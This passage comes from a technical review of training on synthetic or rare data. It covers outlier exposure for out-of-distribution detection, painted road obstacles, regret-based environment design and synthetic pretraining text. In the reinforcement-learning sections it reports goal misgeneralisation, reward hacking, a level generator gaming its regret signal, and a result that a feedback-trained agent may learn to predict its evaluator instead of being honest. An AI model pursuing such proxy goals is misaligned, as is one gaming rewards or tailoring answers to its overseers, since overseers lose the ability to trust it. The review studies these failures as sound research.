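times that of a class centre. For ten classes and an even mixture, this is 0.67. BootOOD trains the network to keep the mixed features close to the mean, so that real outliers may end up there too.

These methods can only combine features the network already computes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. A score based on distance in feature space ranked dogs as more anomalous than known classes only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Mixing the features of cats and trucks would probably not help, because the mixture contains no information about how dogs differ from cats.

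### Painting obstacles into street scenes

An image generator can supply whole new objects for training object detectors. A detector treats everything without a label as background, so ordinary training teaches it to ignore a sofa on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* counters this with SynOE-OD, which adds an "unknown" class and trains the detector to draw boxes around painted-in objects as it does around cars. ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 unusual objects, from penguins to bookshelves. The full training set had 10,702 images containing 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers.

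The researchers varied the share of outliers by replacing some of the painted scenes with the originals, keeping the number of images fixed. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound contain real photographs of unexpected objects. The ID score is for known objects in held-out scenes from the training collection.

| Painted images kept | Outliers among labelled objects | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | ID |
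|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 40.4 |
| 25% | 3.3% | 46.4 | 26.1 | 29.9 | 40.0 |
| 50% | 6.5% | 48.2 | 26.2 | 30.4 | 39.9 |
| 70% | 9.2% | 48.1 | 25.5 | 31.0 | 39.2 |
| 100% | 13.2% | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.2 | 38.7 |

The second column is s if every labelled object counts equally in the loss. (The annotation counts for the full set give 16.0% rather than 13.2%.) A share of about 3% produced 94% of the total gain on RoadObstacle with less than a quarter of the total drop in the ID score. Quadrupling the share added 2.3 points on both RoadObstacle and LostAndFound, added nothing on RoadAnomaly, and lowered the ID score by another 1.3 points.

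Part of the first jump comes from having an "unknown" class. The detector in the top row had none, so the researchers counted every box it drew as an outlier. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, is a stronger baseline. Without any training on outliers, it scored 48.3 on RoadObstacle, 19.5 on RoadAnomaly and 26.4 on LostAndFound. An ordinary detector trained with the painted outliers scored about the same on RoadObstacle and higher on the other two. Some of that ability may come from Grounding DINO itself, which the researchers used to draw the training boxes.

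A detector trained with VOS, which creates outliers in feature space, found 2.9% of the objects in RoadObstacle, compared with 85.2% for SynOE-OD. VOS trains a detector to classify the boxes it already draws, so it does not help when the detector draws no box around an obstacle.

The length of training affected the LostAndFound score more than the share of outliers did. Between the first and fourth pass over the data, the ID score rose from about 34 to 41, while the LostAndFound score fell from 36.1 to 27.5. A developer who picks the final model by its ID score would therefore tend to pick a worse detector of unknown objects.

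### Which known classes lose

Painting an outlier over a known object removes a real training example. The next table compares SynOE-OD's ID scores with those of a detector trained on the original scenes.

| Class | Original annotations | Removed | Original score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 46,745 | 18% | 58.3 | −1.2 |
| Pedestrian | 32,210 | 0% | 42.3 | −0.9 |
| Truck | 8,029 | 33% | 42.8 | −2.2 |
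| Motorcycle | 3,406 | 23% | 47.3 | −2.4 |
| Bicycle | 2,285 | 37% | 35.8 | −3.5 |
| Bus | 1,987 | 0% | 42.4 | −0.7 |
| Trailer | 636 | 33% | 16.6 | −3.2 |

The largest losses were in classes that were both rare and partly painted over. Buses and bicycles were about equally rare, but the researchers had painted over more than a third of the bicycles and none of the buses. Bicycles lost 3.5 points, while buses lost only 0.7. Cars lost 18% of their annotations, but with 38,100 left, their score fell by only 1.2 points.

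Pedestrians and buses, which kept all their annotations, lost 0.8 points on average, compared with 2.5 for the other five classes. This suggests much of the drop in ID performance came from deleting real objects rather than from training on outliers. Painting outliers only on free stretches of road, or never over rare classes, should avoid that part of the drop, although the paper does not test this separately.

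### Correcting the annotations

Image generators don't always paint what the prompt asks for. Of 9,952 cars that Stable Diffusion was supposed to replace, 1,307 came out as cars again. Labelling these as "unknown" would teach the detector that some cars are outliers, and loss-based weights would tend to amplify the error. SynOE-OD therefore runs Grounding DINO on each painted region, with both the requested object and the original class as possible answers, and does one of three things:

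- If it finds the requested object, it redraws the box to fit.
- If it finds the original kind of object, it restores the original image and label.
- If it finds nothing, it removes the box.

Restoring the regenerated cars raised the score for cars from 51.0 to 54.7. Redrawing the boxes of the replaced objects had a larger effect, raising the scores from 1.3 to 46.9 on RoadObstacle and from 1.9 to 29.3 on LostAndFound. It changed the ID score by less than a point.

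Leaving outliers unlabelled in the training images harms the detector more than removing them. When the researchers removed 20 of the 90 kinds of object from the images, the RoadAnomaly score fell from 26.0 to 25.8. When they kept those objects but deleted their labels, it fell to 20.0, because the detector learned to treat them as background. With Grounding DINO as the detector, removing the objects lowered the score from 29.3 to 28.4, and deleting only their labels lowered it to 20.1. It is therefore better to train on a few accurately labelled outliers than on a larger share of badly labelled ones.

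### Outliers written by a language model

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B to write outliers for text classifiers. For outliers close to the known data, the prompt included real examples of that data. For distant ones, such as mathematics problems sent to a toxic-comment classifier, the model first wrote a few seed examples and then used them as patterns for the rest. A filter removed invalid, repetitive or unsuitably long texts.

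A classifier was trained to label text as acceptable, unacceptable or unknown. One task was to judge online comments, and the other was to judge replies to prompts, as a test for misaligned output from language models. The table gives the percentage of real outliers that pass as ordinary when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. "No outliers" gives the best result among four scoring rules applied to a classifier trained without outliers.

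| Task and test outliers | No outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers | ID accuracy, no outliers | ID accuracy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments: mathematics problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Comments: programming problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Comments: film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Comments: implicit hate speech | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
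| Replies: mathematics problems | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Replies: programming problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Replies: sexual content, drugs, weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 | 83.5 | 68.9 |
| Replies: discrimination, hate speech | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 | 83.5 | 79.8 |

Generated outliers worked as well as real ones when the test inputs came from a distant domain. They were much less useful for detecting new kinds of harmful reply, where more than half of the outliers were still classified as ordinary. In one of those tests, in-distribution accuracy fell by 14.6 points, which Abbas and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the known replies and the outliers. Real outliers also lowered accuracy in that test, to 73.5%.

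These tests were fairly favourable, because the language model wrote the kind of outliers that the classifier would face. Detection also transferred somewhat between kinds of outliers. A classifier trained on generated hate speech and mathematics problems caught every programming problem at the same threshold.

Abbas and colleagues also added a detector to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training to teach it what people prefer. The reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, picked the better answer in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of those involving mathematics and code. The detector, a single layer on top of the frozen model, didn't change the scores but identified mathematics and code inputs so that developers could ignore the scores for them. It was right 94.8% of the time after training on generated outliers and 95.2% after training on real ones.

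### Detecting the unfamiliar or generalising to it

None of these studies measured how well the models recognise known classes under changed conditions. SynOE-OD's ID score, for example, was measured on images from the same collection of street scenes as its training data. Li and colleagues did test recognition under changed conditions, and they found that it became much worse.

They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using α = 0.5 (s = 1/3) and real images as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most of the six collections tested, though not on handwritten digits. But it cut accuracy by over 10% on images of the known classes from other sources and on images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images also fell.

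The two goals conflict because they require opposite responses to a shift. To generalise well, a classifier must still confidently recognise a dog in fog, but a detector based on the classifier's confidence works only if that confidence drops on unusual inputs. If all the foggy images in training are outliers, the model learns to treat fog as evidence that no class is right and loses confidence in foggy dogs too. Uniform labels on a very broad set of images can have the same effect for many features at once, including some the model needs to recognise known classes in new conditions.

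There should be less conflict if known objects and outliers appear in the same conditions. SynOE-OD's outliers nearly do, because they share the lighting, camera and road with the cars around them. No one has yet tested whether this protects the detector's accuracy on, say, cars in fog.

Li and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that low confidence is not the same as unfamiliarity. A photograph of several objects may have several correct labels, so a good classifier should be unsure about it even if it is ordinary. On ImageNet, confidence-based scores distinguished such photographs from images of new classes only about 60% of the time. Conversely, networks trained on ImageNet gave confident answers to unfamiliar pictures of plain striped textures.

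An "unknown" class avoids this confusion, but the network has to generalise from the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It correctly classified bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the training outliers must represent those that will occur in use, which they say is unrealistic for autonomous driving.

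SynOE-OD is partial evidence against that last point. Ninety kinds of object on a road are a much better sample of the unknown than cups and skyscrapers. When the researchers removed the 20 kinds that also appear in the test sets, the ordinary detector lost at most 1.5 points on any of the three tests. Removing 20 unrelated kinds lowered its score by up to 0.5 points. With Grounding DINO, the loss on LostAndFound was 3.6 points for the overlapping kinds and 4.1 for the unrelated ones, so variety seems to matter more than guessing the right objects.

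### When unrelated images raise accuracy

Almost the same objective can improve accuracy on the known classes. In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) gave uniform labels to unrelated images to stop a classifier from relying on misleading features. They call the method out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT).

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a probability p to one of them, based on a weighted sum of features. Training on an outlier with a label of ½ changes the weight on each feature in proportion to

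−(p − ½) · (value of the feature)

If a background texture has a value of 1 in the outlier and a weight of 2, and all other features are zero, p is 0.88 and the push on the texture's weight is −0.38. The push continues until the weight reaches zero. A feature absent from the outlier, such as the shape of a cat's ear, has a value of zero, so its weight doesn't change. OAT therefore helps if the outliers share the misleading features of the real data but not the useful ones.

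Setting the outlier weight α too high could still remove information that the classifier needs. Lee and colleagues also combined OAT with adversarial training, which applies adversarial attacks to the outliers as well. In their model of this case, outliers reduce the classifier's weights on useful features too, though more slowly than its weights on misleading ones.

Adding outliers from a large collection of small web images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.4% to 72.5% with only 2,500 real training images, and from 94.5% to 95.2% with the full set. Pictures of characters from *The Simpsons* raised it to 70.1% with 2,500 real images but did not improve it with the full set. The outliers seem to act as a regulariser, which would explain why they help most when real data are scarce. But with 100 real images from ten ImageNet classes, one set of outliers lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 36.2%.

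In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, OAT raised clean accuracy from 85.2% to 86.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.8% to 54.6%. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Increasing α, the weight on the outliers, improved robustness to the PGD attack but reduced robustness to another attack, so testing with PGD alone would lead researchers to set α too high.

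OAT and the 2025 test by Li and colleagues both used collected outliers, so neither directly shows what synthetic outliers would do. Their results for ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 also conflict, even though both trained models towards uniform predictions on outliers. The outlier collections and other training details differed, and no experiment has isolated the cause. The two results on shifted inputs are easier to reconcile, because Lee and colleagues tested attacked images while Li and colleagues tested fog, blur and new sources. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict whether a set of outliers will help without trying it.

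### Reducing the cost to known classes

More recent results also show that outlier exposure can lower ID accuracy, depending on the rest of the training method. In *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara and Aizawa (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100, again with collected outliers. With a method that uses learned coefficients to average the parameters saved at different points in training, ID accuracy fell from 72.6% without outlier exposure to 69.9% with it. Their own version of the method gives the largest component of the final layer's weights a separate coefficient, and its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.7%. Plain fine-tuning scored 73.9% both with and without outliers.

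Their correction thus raised accuracy by about as much as outlier exposure had lowered it for the averaging method, but outlier exposure still lowered accuracy. It improved detection modestly. Using one common score, the corrected network ranked photographed house numbers as more anomalous than ordinary images 88.4% of the time without outlier exposure and 90.1% with it.

BootOOD tries to avoid lowering ID accuracy by using a small extra head for the outliers, which the developer discards after training. The head's loss still changes the features that the classifier uses, but no outlier has to fit into the known classes. ID accuracy went from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10, from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 86.4% to 86.6% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Three methods that train on collected outliers scored 85.1%, 85.0% and 67.9% on the same version of ImageNet.

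Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on BootOOD's outlier loss on CIFAR-100. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered ID accuracy by 1.4% and made detection worse too, so a larger weight did not buy better detection at the expense of accuracy. Halving it to 0.05 also made both slightly worse. (These weights can't be converted to s, because the outlier loss has several parts with weights of their own.)

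BootOOD's explanation for its success is less certain than its accuracy figures. If outliers end up closer to the mean, as it proposes, then the length of the feature vector should identify them. Using length as the score worked best on CIFAR-10, at 92.4%, but reached only 43.1% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. The reported CIFAR-100 result of 83.1% uses a score based on the classifier's uncertainty instead.

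A separate detector is the safest choice for ID accuracy. When Abbas and colleagues replaced the three-label classifier for toxic comments with an unchanged two-label classifier and a separate detector, ID accuracy rose from 90.0% back to 92.0%. The share of film reviews that passed as ordinary also fell, from 10.2% to 8.1%. This approach requires fine-tuning a second model, unless the detector is a single layer like the one on the reward model. Such a layer can use only the features the frozen model already computes, so it would have trouble with dogs if the model had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

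## Rare generated situations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can fail to separate the goal a developer intended from another goal that earns almost the same reward in training. In the mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese is usually in one corner, so the mouse can learn to go to that corner instead of to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still finds its way through the maze to the corner.

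In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the usual place.

### Levels that separate the two goals

A level is one complete situation, here a maze with its walls, starting point and cheese. A program can generate any number of levels. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and going to the corner is a proxy goal.

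A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns less than the best possible true reward. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. In this section, s is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.

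Regret measures how much a policy loses in a level:

regret = best possible return − the policy's return

Return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, a mouse that goes to an empty corner has a regret of 1. If walls block every path to the cheese, every policy has a regret of 0, because none could have earned a higher return.

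### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary training tries to maximise average return over the training levels, but it only gets close to the maximum. Let ε be the tolerance, the largest average shortfall that training might leave. A mouse that pursues the corner as efficiently as possible loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. If its average regret on distinguishing levels is L, its average regret in training is sL, so training can settle on this mouse whenever

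sL ≤ ε

With returns between 0 and 1, L is at most 1, so the wrong goal is always within the tolerance if s ≤ ε.

Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return of 0.99, which is within the tolerance of the best possible return of 1. But its return would be 0 if every maze in deployment had the cheese elsewhere. Giving each distinguishing maze a weight of just over 2 would raise their weighted share s above 2% and rule this mouse out. A mouse that finds the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes would still be acceptable until s passed 4%.

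A developer who doesn't know which wrong goal the agent might learn can't choose these weights by hand. Minimax regret training instead selects the policy whose largest regret over all mixes of levels is as small as possible. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within 0.02 of this has regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and therefore in any mix of them. The mouse that goes to the corner has a worst-case regret of 1, so this objective excludes it however rare the distinguishing mazes are.

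Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both results. The first is only that ordinary training may produce the wrong goal, because the proof does not model which acceptable policies a network tends to learn. The second assumes a search that finds the worst levels. If the search can miss the worst case by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

### Environment design as adaptive weighting

Unsupervised environment design automates this search by choosing training levels according to the agent's current performance. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a version that trains a level generator and two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. *PACE* (2026) describes PAIRED's estimate of regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The generator earns reward for widening this gap, so it should produce levels that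 are hard for the protagonist but possible to solve.

Other methods keep a buffer of useful levels and need no second agent. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) alternates between two kinds of step:

1. It generates new levels, runs the agent on them without training, estimates its regret, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
2. It draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret, trains the agent on them, and updates the estimates.

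A related method, ACCEL, also edits levels that the agent has just trained on, for example by moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. If the buffer contains one maze with the cheese in an unusual place, ACCEL can make many variations of it.

These methods change how often each level is sampled, which in effect gives levels weights that depend on the agent's performance. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that this creates a feedback loop, since the chosen levels change the agent and its results affect which levels are chosen next.

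Loss-based weights in supervised learning also favour whatever the model does badly, including examples it could never get right. Regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent's return with the best possible return, which is also low when a level can't be solved. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by low return instead, mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese usually made up about 80% of the buffer, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated mazes. The resulting agents performed badly even with the cheese in the corner.

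### What happened in the mazes

They compared PLR and ACCEL with domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution throughout training, in three environments:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

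The share s ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until s reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a version of the coin game.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at s = 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact regret worked best and was highly robust in all three environments at every positive share tested. The researchers computed the exact regret by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. PLR with regret estimated from the agent's own results was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

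A domain randomisation run in Cheese in the Corner uses about 1.6 million mazes, so at s = 0.001% only about 16 are distinguishing. Domain randomisation needed a share of 10%, which is 10,000 times higher. The regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than their underlying distribution would have supplied them, except when they used estimated regret in Keys and Chests. However, the share of distinguishing levels in their training fell as s fell, which explains why most of them eventually failed. In theory the rarity of these levels should not matter, but in practice a method has to find one before it can replay it.

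At s = 0, replay has no distinguishing levels to amplify, just as an importance weight cannot help where there are no examples. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the right goal even at s = 0.

Longer training helped domain randomisation only a little. In Cheese on a Dish at s = 0.1%, it gradually stopped learning the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower values of s, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

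Robustness improved with little loss of return on ordinary levels. In both cheese environments, every method earned a high return on ordinary levels at every share of distinguishing levels in training, including 100%. In Keys and Chests, return on ordinary levels dropped only when all the training levels were distinguishing. A mouse that can see where the cheese is can follow one rule that works in both kinds of maze, so the two goals of training do not conflict. The main drawback was that the regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomisation.

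The researchers tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Even the better agents failed when the cheese was in certain positions.

### How the required share depends on the goals

The share needed also depends on how noticeable the proxy goal is, so there is no universal threshold such as 1% or 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input normally marks the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input marked each once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were somewhat robust even at small shares.

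Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences by training 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then having each agent choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Most agents trained on two goals in succession, and their preference for features of the first goal persisted after training on the second. Levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one might therefore work better early in training, before the wrong goal is established, but Brown and Young did not test this.

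### When the regret estimate fails

Outside small mazes, the best possible return in a level is usually impossible to compute. A common substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, using this substitute made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation.

Suppose a mouse in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests spends so long collecting keys that it never opens more than one chest. The best possible result is three, so its true regret is about 2, ignoring delays. But its best and latest results are both one, so its estimated regret is 0 and the level drops out of the buffer. High returns are unlikely to happen by chance in these levels because they have so few chests. ACCEL then makes things worse by multiplying the wrong levels.

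*No Regrets*, by Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, found that the regret estimates used in practice do not correlate with regret. It instead scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes where a few random layouts require the agent to fetch a key before it can reach the goal. Common estimates of regret tend to miss these levels because they need some successful attempts. The paper's new estimate uses the agent's predictions of future return during an episode. If the prediction rises to 0.7 and the agent then receives no reward, the level can get a high score even though the agent has never solved it. The new estimate outperformed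 existing ones, especially when combined with a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it.

Predictions can also be too optimistic, so this method risks giving high scores to impossible levels. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level with a success rate of zero. This could make the method less useful against goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always goes straight to the corner never reaches cheese elsewhere, unless the cheese lies on the way, so the most informative mazes would look impossible. Learnability and the best-return estimate have the same weakness. All three work only if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, perhaps early in training or while exploring.

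A second agent avoids this problem but can create another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which PAIRED's level generator apparently learned to tell the two agents apart. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the measured regret without producing levels useful for training.

Even exact regret can be a poor guide for choosing levels if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose cheese lies behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. Its expected regret is 0.5 whichever it opens. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that the search can get stuck on such levels, so that the agent stops improving elsewhere. The mouse could have an avoidable regret of 0.5 in other mazes and still satisfy the minimax objective. The paper's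 refinement continues training on levels where regret can still fall.

### When the reward is wrong

The maze results depend on the assumptions that the developer can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is correct. The first is often reasonable when the developer has a simulator. The second is harder to guarantee because errors in a reward function are easy to overlook in situations that rarely occur.

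Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else. If such mazes make up 1% of ordinary training and the tolerance is 2%, a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese is still acceptable. Minimax regret would rule this mouse out because it has a regret of 1 in those mazes under the faulty reward. The search would keep supplying them until the mouse learned to go to the corner. The proof still holds, but it now guarantees that the mouse learns the wrong goal. Loss-based weights amplify wrong labels in much the same way.

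A few errors in the reward can completely change the best policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a test on three small random environments, each with 18 combinations of state and action. After a bonus was added to the reward for three of these combinations, the policies that were optimal under the altered rewards reached only the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. The researchers chose the bonuses to cause poor performance, so the test does not show how much damage such errors usually do.

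For some pairs of goals, the two assumptions can't both hold. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's judgement instead of being honest, even if every judgement in training is correct. Only cases where the evaluator is wrong would distinguish these goals, and in those cases the feedback rewards predicting the evaluator's judgement. Giving such cases more weight would make the problem worse. The developer would need a more reliable source of reward for them.

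### Tests outside grid worlds

Recent work has applied environment design to robots, driving and language models. These studies measure how well or how quickly agents learn, but none tests which of two competing goals an agent has learned.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. The table gives the percentage of levels that two of the robots solved. The random levels are scaled down to a quarter of full difficulty, and the new terrain includes stairs, trenches and other structures absent from training.

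| Method | Go1, random | Go1, new terrain | Barkour, random | Barkour, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Domain randomisation, easy levels only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Difficulty follows the robot's success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| Learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
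| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

PLR and ACCEL beat full-range domain randomisation, but training only on easy levels did better than both on random levels, a test that favours easy training because its levels are fairly easy. On new terrain, ACCEL did better than easy training, and so did the simple rule that raises the difficulty when the robot succeeds. Comparing only with full-range domain randomisation would therefore overstate the value of estimating regret. Rankings also changed from robot to robot. One variant of PAIRED did best on new terrain with the Spot robot, solving 23.2% of levels, but solved only 0.1% with the Go2 robot.

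The results for driving are more favourable. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) used prioritised replay to choose among recorded traffic scenarios in a simulator. Its agents reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than with uniform sampling, which reduced training time by 77%. The scores used to prioritise scenarios were based variously on regret, success rates, or how closely the driving resembled the recordings. Because the scenarios came from real traffic, this is evidence for reweighting existing situations, not for generating new ones.

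In *SPADE* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues had a language model write small games as computer programs, then trained the same model to play them. The model also wrote a hint for each game, and the game's estimated regret is the average return with the hint minus the average return without it. In one game, the hint raised the return from 0.30 to 0.65, giving a regret of 0.35. Regret is near zero for games that are impossible even with the hint and for games the model can already solve without it.

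The model's reward for designing a game gives this regret a weight of 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on difficulty and is highest when the model wins between 40% and 60% of the time. The full method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on a fixed set of games that the model had written in advance raised it only to 51.4, and the best fixed set raised it to 53.0. Regret may account for only part of the difference, since the full method also used outside documents to make the games more varied and kept a memory of earlier games.

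The assumption that the reward is correct is especially hard to meet here because the model writes both the game and its reward code. The basic checks confirm that the code is valid and runs, but a game that rewards the wrong behaviour could still pass them. If the hint explains how to earn that reward, the game could also get a high regret score.

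## Synthetic text in language-model training

Training on generated text is common, although few language models write their own training games, as in *SPADE*. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of language-model training. Some of it consists of ordinary web pages rewritten to be easier to learn from. Other generated documents describe situations rare on the web, such as an AI system turning down a chance to avoid being shut down.

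### Where the text enters and what sets its share

Language-model training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly web text. Midtraining, a shorter stage, continues this next-token prediction on selected documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, first by fine-tuning on example conversations and then, often, by training on pairs of better and worse answers.

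Tokens normally have equal weight, so s is the synthetic fraction of all the tokens that count toward the loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, fixed the total number of training tokens, T. They used m synthetic tokens once each and filled the rest of the budget by repeating n real tokens:

s = m/T

repetitions of the real text = (T − m)/n

In the smaller experiment, T was 200 billion, n was 10 billion and m was 75 billion, so s was 0.375 and each real document appeared 12.5 times. Raising m to 100 billion raises s to 0.5 and reduces the repetitions to 10, so changing s also changes how often each real document is repeated.

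Loss weights can also change s without changing the text, as they did for mathematics in *Beyond Data Schedule*.

In fine-tuning, the loss usually covers only the assistant's replies, so counting examples can be misleading. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared about 2,500 generated documents with a similar number of question-and-answer pairs. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens to the loss and the pairs only 0.19 million. In a mix of the two sets, the pairs would make up about half of the examples but less than 4% of the loss weight.

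### The best share for general ability

To get more out of a fixed collection of real text, Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in it and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write one document of each pair from the other. They then used this model to write new documents based on the real ones. They didn't use a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the original collection.

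A model trained on 10 billion real tokens repeated 20 times averaged 47.7% accuracy on six question-answering tests. With synthetic text at s = 0.375, accuracy rose to 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion different real tokens reached 53.2%, so the synthetic text provided about 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text. The synthetic text helped even though 15% of its documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real documents.

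The best share depended on the test. As s rose from 0 to 0.5, the model kept getting better at predicting held-out text in two collections, but most question-answering scores peaked near s = 0.375. With 50 billion real tokens and a budget of one trillion, s = 0.125 was better than 0 or 0.25 on every test but one. The formula for estimating a mean would predict a lower best share with more real data, as seen here, but three values of s are too few to locate the best one precisely.

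Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages in several formats and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. The table gives the average score on twelve tests. In the mixed runs, half of the tokens came from FineWeb-HQ, a set of educational web pages that also supplied the pages they rewrote.

| Format of the synthetic text | Synthetic only (s = 1) | Mixed (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
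| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

FineWeb-HQ alone scored 11.82, and DCLM, the best of the real web collections tested, scored 13.77. Mixing helped with three of the formats. The difference of 0.11 for mathematics problems is smaller than the variation between repeated runs (0.16 to 0.49).

In a separate sweep from 10% to 90% synthetic text, every mix scored above the baseline of 13.8, and the best scores, about 16.8, came with 60% to 80% synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues also cite an earlier study of more than 1,000 models in which training was considerably faster with about 30% synthetic text.

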